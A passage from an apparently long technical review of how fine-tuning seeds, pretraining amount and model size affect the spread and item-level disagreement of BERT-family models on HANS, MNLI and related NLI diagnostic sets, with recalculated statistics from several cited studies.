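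These kappas appear to measure whether two copies are right on the same examples, although Diender describes them as covering all predictions. McCoy and colleagues found that two BERT copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI examples. With three about equally common labels, chance agreement is one-third, so kappa for the labels would be about 0.90. If each prediction is instead scored only as right or wrong, chance agreement at 84% accuracy is 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73, and similar raw agreement gives a kappa close to the published 0.76.

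On that reading, the kappas imply that one of two BERT copies was right and the other wrong on about 6.5% of the MNLI examples, compared with about 9% for two RoBERTa copies. Disagreement on individual in-distribution examples was more than a third higher for RoBERTa, while mean accuracy was two points higher. The mixed hardware may explain some of the difference in disagreement. Diender suggests that the BERT copies may have agreed more because they all relied on the same shortcuts.

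On the non-entailment half of HANS, kappa was higher for RoBERTa than for BERT on the subsequence examples (0.88 against 0.75) and the constituent examples (0.87 against 0.57), and about the same on the lexical overlap examples (0.63 against 0.65). On the subsequence examples, though, two RoBERTa copies gave different answers slightly more often than two BERT copies did, about 4% of the time against about 3%, when kappa is converted back in the same way. The BERT copies answered "entailment" on about 95% of these examples, so most of their agreement is treated as chance when kappa is calculated.

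Diender also calculated kappa for each category as a whole, which mixes easy and hard sentence types. The RoBERTa copies get around half of some types right and almost none of others, and because the same types are hard for all the copies, this raises the kappa between seeds.

The constituent figure also looks slightly too high. A kappa of 0.87 implies that two RoBERTa copies gave different answers to about 5% of the examples, so their accuracies on a sentence type could differ by at most about 5 points on average. But the standard deviations by sentence type imply an average difference of almost 7 points, if scores are roughly normally distributed. The highest kappa compatible with those standard deviations is about 0.83. That is still well above BERT's 0.57, so agreement on this category probably did rise.

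### Conflicting summaries

Diender's summaries of the comparison are inconsistent. In the introduction to the thesis, Diender calls RoBERTa "more susceptible to changes in random initialization", but in the analysis of lexical overlap, Diender writes that RoBERTa is less unstable than BERT. In the discussion, Diender writes that the seed has more influence on the strategy a copy learns with RoBERTa than with BERT, but not on how well the copy generalises. In the conclusion, Diender writes that the variation in overall performance was largely similar for the two models.

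The first statement fits item-level disagreement on MNLI, the second fits four lexical-overlap types, and the last fits the average standard deviation over all fifteen types. None holds for the spread in general, because it rose on some sentences and fell on others.

An earlier comparison is also inconclusive. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base with ten seeds each and divided each model's standard deviation on HANS by its standard deviation on MNLI, adjusting for the number of examples. The adjusted ratio was 10.95 for BERT and 15.42 for RoBERTa. Without the adjustment, scores varied about 6 times as much on HANS as on MNLI for BERT and about 9 times as much for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's ratio could be higher because it varied more on HANS or because it varied less on MNLI. With only ten seeds per model, a difference of this size could also be due to chance. Because Zhou and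 colleagues scored HANS as a whole, a fall on subject-object swap and a rise on passives would partly cancel out.

### Varying only the amount of pretraining

Two other experiments come closer to changing only the amount of pretraining. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared BERT models pretrained for the usual one million steps with models pretrained for two million. The longer training raised mean accuracy on MNLI by 0.7 points, a small but statistically clear gain. On two smaller tasks, RTE and MRPC, the difference could have been chance. The comparison covers only in-distribution means, so it doesn't show how the extra steps affected the spread on a diagnostic set.

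In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied which of two rules a model prefers when both fit the fine-tuning data. They pretrained RoBERTa models from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books, chose three models for each corpus size, and compared these twelve with the public RoBERTa-base.

The diagnostic set, MSGS, has 20 tasks, each of which pairs one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. In one task, every positive training sentence has its main verb in the "-ing" form and contains the word "the", and no negative sentence has either feature. A model can fit the training data perfectly by learning either the grammatical rule or the surface rule. Each test sentence has only one of the two features, so the model's predictions show which rule it learned.

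The score is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical rule. It is +1 if the model always follows the grammatical rule and −1 if it always follows the surface rule. If the test has equal numbers of positive and negative examples and the model has the same accuracy a on both, the score is 2a − 1.

Warstadt and colleagues first checked that the models could detect each feature when it was the only one that predicted the label. Most could, even with little pretraining, but models pretrained on less than 100 million words failed to learn two grammatical features. The main analysis leaves out runs that failed this check, so a model that uses the surface rule shows a preference for it, since it could have used the grammatical one.

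They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with examples that only the grammatical rule classifies correctly, to measure how much contrary evidence it takes to change a model's preference.

| Pretraining text | Preferred rule with no contrary examples | Contrary examples needed before the grammatical rule takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | Surface | More than 1% |
| 10 million words | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
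| 100 million words | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words (RoBERTa-base) | Often grammatical, but still surface much of the time | Change already under way at 0% |

The preference also depended on the features. Most models ignored sentence length even with no contrary examples, but they strongly preferred a rule based on whether the sentence was in title case. RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually chose grammar over the presence of the word "the".

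The models trained on 10 million to 1 billion words give the cleanest comparison, because they are all the same size and their text comes from similar sources. The models trained on 1 million words are smaller, with 45 million weights rather than 125 million. RoBERTa-base is the same size as the larger models, but its developers used other kinds of text and a different training run. The step from 1 billion to 30 billion words, where the grammatical preference appears, therefore changes more than the quantity of text.

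Warstadt and colleagues ran 3,471 fine-tunings but did not measure spread across fine-tuning seeds. They fine-tuned each pretrained model once at each of three learning rates for every task and share of contrary examples. Differences between runs therefore reflect both the learning rate and the pretraining run, and RoBERTa-base has only three runs per condition. The paper plots the variation but gives no standard deviations. In the pooled results, some RoBERTa-base runs follow one rule and some follow the other, but part of this split comes from differences between tasks.

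The results suggest why BERT copies might disagree where RoBERTa copies don't. MNLI contains some contrary examples, pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* counted 727 of them (0.19% of the training set), more than the 261 (0.07%) counted in 2019. Removing such pairs from the training data lowered accuracy on HANS for every model in the study, while removing the same number of random examples did not. In the MSGS experiments, models pretrained on 1 billion words changed rules when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training examples were contrary, and RoBERTa-base needed no more than 0.1% even on one of the tasks with title capitals. BERT was pretrained on 3.3 billion words, an amount between those two. It could be close to the point where the evidence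 in MNLI is just enough to change its preference, so that small differences between runs matter, while RoBERTa is past that point for simple word order and only approaching it for passives.

The analogy is rough because Warstadt and colleagues expect inference tasks to need more pretraining than their simple grammatical ones. But *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* found a similar pattern in small models pretrained on statements about the positions of cities. The fine-tuning task was to compute angles between cities within one region, and the out-of-distribution test mixed cities from two regions. The paper fine-tuned each of seven pretrained models with 14 different data orders. Models that generalised clearly well or clearly badly did so regardless of the order, and only those in between varied much.

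A ceiling effect can't explain why the good models were stable, because even the best of the 278 pretrained models in the study reached only 50% accuracy on the out-of-distribution test. But all of them had the same amount of pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining on more text makes an unstable model stable.

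## Base against large encoders on HANS and other diagnostic sets

BERT and RoBERTa each come in a base version and a large version with about three times as many weights. Within each family, both versions were pretrained on the same text, so comparing them is a cleaner test of size than comparing BERT with RoBERTa is of pretraining. In 2020 and 2021, three research groups fine-tuned both sizes on MNLI with several seeds. The large version always had higher mean accuracy on HANS, but its accuracy sometimes varied less across seeds than the base version's and sometimes more.

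### Ten encoders and two training programs

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned ten encoders with between 4 million and 355 million weights, once with the standard training program from the HuggingFace software library and once with their own program. The table gives overall accuracy on HANS, where a model that always follows the shortcut gets 50%. ALBERT, a variant of BERT, has so few weights because it shares them between layers.

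| Model | Weights (millions) | Own program: mean | Standard deviation (points) | Runs | HuggingFace program: mean | Standard deviation (points), 3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 50% | 0.02 | 5 | 50% | 0 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | 52.3% | 0.3 | 10 | 51.0% | 0.04 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 | 51.1% | 0.3 | 5 | 50.4% | 0.14 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 52% | 0.4 | 5 | 51.0% | 0.26 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 69% | 4 | 16 | 54.0% | 0.78 |
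| BERT-large | 340 | 77.8% | 2.4 | 3 | 72.0% | 1.97 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 77.7% | 1.7 | 10 | 73.1% | 1.13 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 82.05% | 1 | 3 | 79.95% | 0.56 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 69.2% | 2.2 | 4 | 66.6% | 0.78 |
| ALBERT-large | 17 | 70.5% | 1.6 | 4 | 70.6% | 2.91 |

With their own program, the spread across seeds first rises with model size and then falls. The four smallest BERTs stay within about 2 points of the shortcut score and hardly vary. The standard deviation is 4 points for BERT-base, 2.4 for BERT-large and 1 for RoBERTa-large.

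The standard deviation grew tenfold from BERT-medium to BERT-base. With 5 and 16 runs, even an increase of about threefold would be hard to attribute to chance, so the rise is well supported. But a floor effect would also produce it, because the smaller models follow the shortcut on almost every example, which leaves their scores little room to vary.

The drop in standard deviation from BERT-base to BERT-large could easily be chance, because BERT-large had only three runs. The 95% confidence interval for its true standard deviation is 1.2 to 15 points. With three runs, a model's standard deviation would have to be below about 0.6 points to be distinguishable from BERT-base's 4, and even RoBERTa-large's is 1. Only the drop from BERT-base to RoBERTa-base, from 4 points to 1.7, is supported by enough runs, and it exceeds the required factor of 1.9. Those two models are nearly the same size,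 so this is evidence about pretraining.

Which model varies most also depends on the training program. With the HuggingFace program, BERT-base scored only 54% with a standard deviation of 0.78, and BERT-large varied more than any other BERT or RoBERTa model. The larger ALBERT model varied more than the smaller one with the HuggingFace program but less with the other program.

Changing the program moved BERT-base's mean by 15 points, far more than a typical change of seed did. Bhargava and colleagues note that published HANS scores for BERT-base ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%, and that they reached 69% without changing the architecture. They suggest that a different batch size may explain why their program produced more variation between runs. The spread in the table therefore depends on both the model and the recipe, so a size comparison made with one recipe may not hold for another.

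Freezing the pretrained weights also lowered the scores. Bhargava and colleagues trained adapters, small networks inserted into each layer that, like LoRA, leave the original weights fixed. With adapters, BERT-base scored 51% on HANS, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base 57%, and RoBERTa-large 76%. The larger model in each family still scored higher, but each model was run only once, so the results don't measure variation across seeds.

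### What the overall score hides

If every seed scores close to 100% on the entailment half of HANS, an overall accuracy of p corresponds to 2p − 1 on the non-entailment half, and the standard deviation there is twice the overall one. On that assumption, with Bhargava and colleagues' own program, BERT-base averages 38% on the non-entailment half with a standard deviation of 8 points, BERT-large 56% with 4.8, and RoBERTa-large 64% with 2. The larger models score well below 100%, so a ceiling effect can't explain their smaller spread. The normalised spreads, in the same order, are about 0.16, 0.10 and 0.04 with this program, and 0.06, 0.08 and 0.02 with the HuggingFace program.

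Doubling may still give too small a figure. A model that rejects more of the shortcut's wrong answers under one seed may also reject some true entailments. The loss on one half then partly cancels the gain on the other, which reduces the change in the overall score.

Averaging over sentence types hides even more variation. The hundred copies of BERT-base that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned had standard deviations of 12, 4 and 2 points on the three categories in the non-entailment half. The standard deviation of the three-category average would be about 4 points if the categories varied independently and 6 if they moved together. Including the entailment half brings that down to 2 or 3. A larger model could therefore be much more or much less consistent about word order, and the standard deviation of the overall score would change by only a point or so.

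### Ten seeds on twelve diagnostic sets

Zhou and colleagues used more seeds and tests. They fine-tuned the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet (a similar model with a different pretraining task) with ten seeds each and the same settings throughout. They trained on MNLI combined with SNLI, an older collection of sentence pairs, and tested on HANS and eleven other diagnostic sets, including a "stress test" with parts on numerical reasoning, negation, antonyms and word overlap.

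An adjusted ratio compares a model's standard deviation on a diagnostic set with its standard deviation on MNLI. From base to large, this ratio rose on HANS for BERT and XLNet, meaning their results became less stable relative to MNLI, and fell for RoBERTa. On the numerical test, it rose for all three models. The raw figures in the appendix show a different pattern.

| Model | MNLI standard deviation | HANS mean | HANS standard deviation | HANS ratio | Numerical mean | Numerical standard deviation | Numerical ratio |
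|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.24 | 62.3% | 1.51 | 10.95 | 39.0% | 3.76 | 13.65 |
| BERT-large | 0.17 | 72.4% | 1.78 | 18.47 | 49.6% | 4.20 | 21.88 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.12 | 72.5% | 1.02 | 15.42 | 52.8% | 3.39 | 25.75 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.17 | 75.9% | 0.99 | 10.27 | 61.3% | 5.25 | 27.38 |
| XLNet-base | 0.28 | 66.3% | 1.08 | 6.60 | 40.3% | 4.31 | 13.33 |
| XLNet-large | 0.20 | 75.8% | 1.22 | 10.67 | 62.1% | 3.63 | 15.93 |

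Most of the change in the HANS ratios comes from the standard deviation on MNLI. BERT's ratio rose by 69%, but its standard deviation on HANS rose by only 18%, and the rest is due to a smaller standard deviation on MNLI. RoBERTa's ratio fell by a third while its standard deviation on HANS stayed the same. XLNet's ratio on the numerical test rose even though its raw standard deviation on that test fell. RoBERTa-base had a higher HANS ratio than BERT-base because, although it varied less on both HANS and MNLI, the difference was larger on MNLI.

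On HANS, the spread across seeds barely changed with model size. The large model's standard deviation was 1.18 times the base model's for BERT, 0.97 times for RoBERTa and 1.13 times for XLNet. With ten seeds per model, the two would have to differ by a factor of about 2 to rule out chance. Pooling the three families gives an average rise of 9%, with a 95% interval from a 27% fall to a 62% rise. The comparison could have missed a modest effect in either direction, but it seems unlikely that the larger models halve the spread under this recipe.

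Normalising the spread doesn't change the result. If accuracy on the entailment half is again close to perfect, the normalised spread on the non-entailment half goes from 0.070 in the base model to 0.072 in the large one for BERT, from 0.041 to 0.040 for RoBERTa and from 0.046 to 0.049 for XLNet. The estimated mean accuracy on that half rises by 20 points from base to large for BERT, 7 for RoBERTa and 19 for XLNet.

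Negation was the only subject on which size clearly affected the spread, with large models varying more than base models. From base to large, the standard deviation on the negation part of the stress test more than doubled for all three models, from 0.65 to 1.55 points for BERT, from 0.63 to 2.04 for RoBERTa and from 0.56 to 3.25 for XLNet. The mean scores rose by only 3 to 7 points, from between 55% and 57% to between 60% and 62%, so the extra variation can't come from scores rising off a floor or reaching the middle of the scale.

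Across all twelve diagnostic sets and three families, the raw standard deviation rose with size in 23 cases, fell in 11 and stayed the same in 2. These cases are not independent, since one of the two other numerical sets includes examples from the stress test. Most of the changes are small. Apart from the negation results, the only one that exceeds a factor of 2 is XLNet's fall from 0.63 to 0.23 on a set that tests word knowledge, where its mean was already 96%. Part of that fall is due to the mean approaching the 100% ceiling, although the normalised spread also halved.

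A model can have a small spread and still do poorly on HANS. ESIM, a network from before BERT, had the lowest standard deviation of any model Zhou and colleagues tested, 0.15 points, but scored only 49.9%.

Some of the difference between seeds might reflect when training stopped, because scores on the diagnostic sets fluctuated during training while MNLI scores stayed smooth. Zhou and colleagues therefore used 80% of each diagnostic set to choose BERT-base's stopping point and tested on the other 20%. This did not consistently reduce the spread between seeds. On HANS, the mean rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation barely changed, from 1.57 to 1.51 points. The standard deviation fell from 3.49 to 2.64 on the numerical test and rose from 0.88 to 2.70 on the word-overlap part of the stress test.

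### Why a thousand test sentences don't average out

Ten runs on 30,000 HANS examples differ by several points, even though a test that long should average out chance variation in single answers. The difference comes from the covariance part of the variance decomposition that Zhou and colleagues used. The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances of all its pairs. Each example paired with itself gives a single-example variance, and the remaining pairs give the covariance part.

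If the answers are independent, the covariance part is zero. The single-example part is (1/N²) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for N examples, where pᵢ is the share of seeds that answer example i correctly. If p is the mean accuracy, the average of the pᵢ² is at least p², so the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is at most p(1 − p). Independent answers therefore give a standard deviation of at most √(p(1 − p)/N).

If errors on different sentences were independent, the standard deviation of accuracy on 1,000 HANS sentences with a mean accuracy of 19% would be at most √(0.19 × 0.81/1,000), or about 0.012. The standard deviation among the hundred BERT-base copies on subject-object swap was 0.17, about 14 times larger. The variance was nearly 190 times larger, so covariance between sentences accounts for more than 99% of it.

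The same algebra gives the normalised spread a concrete meaning. Suppose that all the examples are equally hard and that every pair has the same correlation ρ across seeds. Then

Var(accuracy) = p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

As N grows, the last term vanishes and the normalised spread approaches √ρ. For subject-object swap, the correlation is about 0.19, so the thousand sentences distinguish two seeds about as well as five independent sentences would. Adding more sentences of the same kind would hardly reduce the spread. A larger model reduces the normalised spread on such a test only if the correctness of a seed's answers becomes less correlated across sentences.

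Zhou and colleagues published the split between independent variance and covariance only for BERT, but covariance also dominates in the large models. If the answers to HANS's 30,000 examples varied independently across seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy could not exceed 0.29 points at any mean. RoBERTa-large had a standard deviation of 0.99 points, so at least nine-tenths of its variance comes from examples whose answers change together.

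*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) shows that the covariance part, multiplied by N/(N − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance in accuracy across seeds on an unlimited supply of new examples from the same source. The single-example part is noise from having a finite test set. Across 1,000 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds, the estimated standard deviation was 0.03 points on the in-distribution test set and 0.26 points on a set of sketches.

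Jordan also fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a small set of sentence pairs labelled as paraphrases or not. In-distribution accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. Subtracting the single-example noise reduced these to 0.21 and 2.08, so the larger model varied about ten times as much. This is by far the best-powered comparison of the two sizes, but Jordan treats BERT-large as pathologically unstable, with accuracy that can differ by more than 15 points between runs. Some runs of a large model may train badly on a small training set. Such failures also make in-distribution accuracy vary, which distinguishes them from runs that learn different rules that fit the data equally well. In the HANS experiments, BERT-large's MNLI scores varied by only 0.02 to 0.2 points, so failed runs don't explain its variation on HANS.

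### Learning from a few counterexamples

Larger models might agree more across seeds if they made better use of the few MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailment pairs from MNLI, starting with those that had the highest word overlap. After they removed 6.4% this way, most of the pretrained models scored near chance on HANS, no better than a BERT without pretraining. RoBERTa-large scored only slightly better than the others.

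The larger and better-pretrained models learned more from the counterexamples in the training data, but neither size nor pretraining led the models to reject the shortcut without them. With the full training set, mean accuracy on HANS was 62.5% for BERT-base, 71.4% for BERT-large, 74.1% for RoBERTa-base and 77.1% for RoBERTa-large.

Counterexamples also take longer to learn. BERT-base's accuracy on held-out counterexamples levelled off around the tenth epoch, compared with the fifth for MNLI as a whole, and its loss on the training counterexamples took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) likewise found that models adopted the overlap shortcut early in training and gave it up later, and that larger models relied on it less. RoBERTa-large was 2.2% more accurate than RoBERTa-base on the ordinary test and scored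 79% lower on a measure of reliance on the shortcut.

The benefit of size depends on how many counterexamples a model needs to learn a rule. Tu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on QQP question pairs and tested them on PAWS, whose paired questions contain the same words in a different order, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" QQP has only 247 pairs that contradict the word-matching shortcut, and PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS. When trained on examples from the diagnostic sets, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS with almost 12,000 examples. When they were fine-tuned on QQP alone, PAWS scores rose from 36.1% for BERT base to 40.1% for BERT large, but fell from 42.6% for RoBERTa base to 39.5% for RoBERTa large.

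The effect on spread is less clear, because the paper reports two different standard deviations on HANS for what appear to be the same BERT-base runs. One table gives 3.4 points over five seeds, compared with 0.6 for BERT-large, so the spread fell by a factor of nearly 6. With five seeds per model, a factor of 3.1 is enough to make chance unlikely, so this would be the clearest sign in these experiments that size reduces the spread. Another table gives 0.2 for BERT-base, and if that figure is right, the spread rose with size.

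The paper's results by category suggest that the overall standard deviation is 3.4 points rather than 0.2. The standard deviations for the three shortcuts are 4.9, 4.8 and 1.2 points. An overall figure of 0.2 would require a correlation below −0.93 across seeds between scores on the lexical-overlap and constituent examples. A figure of 3.4 would require an average correlation of roughly 0.8 between the categories. That is also surprisingly high, since Juneja and colleagues found that BERT copies that relied less on one shortcut relied more on another, but it is more plausible than a correlation below −0.93.

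From base to large, RoBERTa's standard deviation on HANS rose from 0.9 to 1.6 points. On PAWS it rose for both families, from 0.8 to 1.8 for BERT and from 1.9 to 4.8 for RoBERTa. The 4.8 probably includes some failed training runs, because RoBERTa-large had a standard deviation of 3.1 points even on ordinary QQP questions. None of these increases is large enough to rule out chance with five seeds.

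### The same four models in four experiments

All three groups tested BERT and RoBERTa on HANS, so their results can be compared. Each cell gives the change from base to large.

| Experiment | Seeds per model | BERT mean | BERT standard deviation | RoBERTa mean | RoBERTa standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhargava and colleagues, own program | 3 to 16 | 69% to 77.8% | 4 to 2.4 | 77.7% to 82.05% | 1.7 to 1 |
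| Bhargava and colleagues, HuggingFace program | 3 | 54.0% to 72.0% | 0.78 to 1.97 | 73.1% to 79.95% | 1.13 to 0.56 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 10 | 62.3% to 72.4% | 1.51 to 1.78 | 72.5% to 75.9% | 1.02 to 0.99 |
| Tu and colleagues | 5 | 62.5% to 71.4% | 3.4 (or 0.2) to 0.6 | 74.1% to 77.1% | 0.9 to 1.6 |

The mean rises in all eight comparisons, by 3 to 18 points. The standard deviation falls in five and rises in three, or falls in four and rises in four if the lower figure for Tu and colleagues' BERT-base is correct. One of the falls, from 1.02 to 0.99, is negligible.

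The pattern is slightly more regular when BERT is compared with RoBERTa at the same size. RoBERTa has the lower standard deviation in six of eight comparisons, if 3.4 is the right figure. One exception involves the BERT-base that scored 54% with the HuggingFace program, which was too close to the floor to vary much. The other is the pair of large models in Tu and colleagues' experiment. The evidence that better pretraining reduced the spread of overall HANS scores is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that size did, though Diender's results by sentence type show that the overall spread can fall while the spread on particular kinds of sentence rises.

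RoBERTa-base, with little more than a third as many weights, also matched BERT-large's mean in both of Bhargava and colleagues' set-ups. Bhargava and colleagues caution that this may reflect luck in the one pretraining run behind each public model. More fine-tuning seeds can't settle that, since every fine-tuned copy of a model starts from the same pretrained weights.

### Size and ordinary changes of data

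HANS and PAWS contain sentences chosen to make a shortcut fail. On more ordinary changes of data, larger models less reliably improved even the mean score. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared thirteen models on seven datasets, training them on one kind of text and testing them on another. Larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not narrow the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores.

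After training on short film reviews by critics, BERT-base lost 4.4 points on long reviews by ordinary viewers, and BERT-large lost 5.3. BERT-large still scored slightly higher on the long reviews, at 88.3% against 87.5%, because it had started higher. It did worse than BERT-base at rating how similar two sentences are. When both models were trained on headlines and tested on other sentences from the news, their correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100, was 69.9 for BERT-base and 63.6 for BERT-large.

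RoBERTa-large lost less than BERT-large in both cases and scored 75.5 on the second. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that larger and more diverse pretraining data can improve robustness where a larger model does not. But they did not report the spread across seeds, so a six-point gap between BERT-base and BERT-large could come from an unlucky run of the larger model.

Mean accuracy doesn't rise steadily with size in much larger models either. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tested Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights after training on data with planted shortcuts. On one instruction-following task with the shortcut at its 90% setting, the 70-billion-weight model had the lowest accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, 31.4% against 33.4% and 33.8%. After DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it had the highest,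 38.2% against 37.2% and 35.8%. These gaps are no wider than the standard deviations that several of the smaller encoders showed on HANS, so a different seed might reorder the models.

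## Disagreement on single examples across five sizes of BERT

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) measured how often two fine-tuned copies of a model answer the same example differently, which total scores on HANS can't show. They did this for five sizes of BERT. On ordinary MNLI examples, two copies that differed only in their fine-tuning seed disagreed 7.2% of the time for the smallest model and 8.6% for the largest. This is the main evidence that a larger model can depend more on the fine-tuning seed, but it comes from in-distribution data.

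### Fifty copies of each size

Each public BERT model comes from a single pretraining run, so Zhong and colleagues pretrained their own, ranging from BERT-mini, with 4 layers, to BERT-large, with 24. They pretrained each size with ten seeds and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each of three tasks, giving fifty fine-tuned models per size for each task. The tasks were MNLI, the QQP question pairs and SST-2, a set of phrases from film reviews labelled positive or negative.

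To save computation, they pretrained on shorter stretches of text than the original BERT used, though for twice as many steps. The larger models lost some accuracy as a result. Their BERT-base scored 81.2% on MNLI and their BERT-large 83.8%, which are 2.6 and 3.0 points below the public versions. The three smaller models came within 0.7 points of theirs.

They also held back 50,000 MNLI training pairs to enlarge the test set to about 60,000. With that many examples, the choice of test items moves a disagreement rate of 8% by only about 0.1 percentage points, too little to explain a rise from 7.2% to 8.6%.

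The training settings might explain part of the difference between model sizes. For each size, Zhong and colleagues used whichever of nine combinations of learning rate and batch size gave the best accuracy. A size that did best with a higher learning rate could vary more between seeds for that reason alone.

### Equal scores, different answers

Fine-tuned copies of a model with the same total score can still disagree on many individual examples. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned BERT-large and RoBERTa-large with 20 seeds on three small tasks and compared the standard deviation of scores with finer-grained measures, including pairwise disagreement. The measures tended to diverge more when the models were more stable, so a small standard deviation does not reliably indicate how often individual answers change between seeds.

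The MNLI results of Zhong and colleagues show how large the gap can be:

| Model | Disagreement, same pretrained model | Disagreement, different pretraining seeds | Standard deviation of total accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-mini | 7.2% | 10.7% | 0.2 |
| BERT-small | 7.2% | 10.7% | 0.3 |
| BERT-medium | 8.0% | 10.7% | 0.3 |
| BERT-base | 8.5% | 10.6% | 0.2 |
| BERT-large | 8.6% | 10.1% | 0.2 |

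Two copies of BERT-base disagreed on about 8% of the examples, but their accuracies differed by only 0.1 points. The disagreements were split almost evenly between examples that only the first copy got right and examples that only the second got right, about 4% of all examples each, so they nearly cancelled out in total accuracy. The standard deviation of total accuracy has no trend with model size, so total scores alone don't show the rise in disagreement.

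### Bias and two kinds of variance

Zhong and colleagues split the error on each example into three parts. Let c be 1 if a copy answers the example correctly and 0 if not, and let P and F stand for the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The error rate on the example, averaged over all seeds, is the sum of:

- squared bias, (1 − E[c])², which measures how wrong the average answer is
- pretraining variance, Var_P(E_F[c]), which measures how much the average over fine-tuning seeds changes from one pretrained model to another
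- fine-tuning variance, E_P(Var_F[c]), which measures how much the answer changes between fine-tuning seeds when the pretrained model stays the same

Suppose fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model answer an example correctly 90% of the time, and copies of another do so 50% of the time. The average is 0.7, so the squared bias is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The two rates lie 0.2 above and below the average, so the pretraining variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The fine-tuning variance is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.17. The three parts add up to 0.30, the error rate.

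The next table gives the averages over all MNLI test examples. The last column compares fine-tuning variance with a(1 − a), the largest value possible for a model with mean accuracy a.

| Model | Squared bias | Pretraining variance | Fine-tuning variance | Total error | Fine-tuning variance as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-mini | 0.203 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.256 | 19% |
| BERT-small | 0.179 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.232 | 20% |
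| BERT-medium | 0.157 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.211 | 24% |
| BERT-base | 0.134 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 0.187 | 28% |
| BERT-large | 0.111 | 0.007 | 0.043 | 0.161 | 32% |

Squared bias nearly halves from BERT-mini to BERT-large, while fine-tuning variance rises by about a fifth. Variance stops rising at BERT-base, but it keeps rising as a share of the maximum possible, which shrinks as accuracy improves. Similarly, in the comparison between BERT and RoBERTa, copies of the more accurate model agreed less with each other on MNLI.

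The published disagreement rates of 7.2% and 8.6% are twice the fine-tuning variances of 0.036 and 0.043. If each fine-tuned copy of a pretrained model answers an example correctly with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), and the chance that exactly one of two copies is right is 2p(1 − p). The published rates therefore appear to leave out cases in which both copies are wrong but choose different labels, so disagreement over labels would be somewhat higher.

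Pretraining variance fell by slightly more than fine-tuning variance rose, and their sum stayed close to 0.05 at every size. Repeating pretraining and fine-tuning with new seeds would therefore change about as many answers for BERT-large as for BERT-mini. However, the fine-tuning seed accounts for 86% of the variance in BERT-large, compared with 68% in BERT-mini.

Estimates of pretraining variance need correcting because an average over five fine-tuning runs is noisy. The noise adds a fifth of the fine-tuning variance to the apparent variance between pretrained models. For BERT-large, that is about 0.009, more than the pretraining variance of 0.007. Zhong and colleagues estimated and subtracted this noise; otherwise, the fall in pretraining variance would have looked much smaller.

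### Comparing examples at equal bias

An example that every copy gets right has no bias and no variance. Larger models get more examples right every time, which lowers their average variance even if their answers to difficult examples are no more stable. Zhong and colleagues therefore also compared examples with the same squared bias, fitting a smooth curve of variance against squared bias for each model size.

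According to the paper's appendix, larger models still usually have higher fine-tuning variance at every level of bias on MNLI, QQP and SST-2, except when BERT-mini is compared with BERT-medium on SST-2. BERT-large also has lower pretraining variance than BERT-base throughout.

These two findings are not independent, though, because answers are scored as right or wrong. If b is an example's error rate over all seeds, its squared bias is b² and its total variance is b(1 − b). Any example with a squared bias of 0.09 has an error rate of 0.3 and a total variance of 0.21, whatever the model's size. At equal bias, model sizes can differ only in how the total variance divides between pretraining and fine-tuning. The control therefore shows that the fine-tuning seed accounts for a larger share of the variance in larger models, but it can't show that their answers are less stable overall.

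Zhong and colleagues found the same trend when they repeated the comparison using the probability that each copy gave to the correct label. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the mean determines the total variance. With probabilities it doesn't, since every copy could give the correct label a probability of 0.7, and the variance would be zero. The trend therefore doesn't depend only on how right and wrong answers are scored. It could still reflect larger models giving probabilities closer to 0 or 1, which would raise the variance at the same mean.

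Someone who fine-tunes one public model never sees the pretraining variance. The rise in fine-tuning variance therefore makes their results less consistent, even if it only offsets greater agreement between pretraining runs.

### Examples on which the larger model is worse

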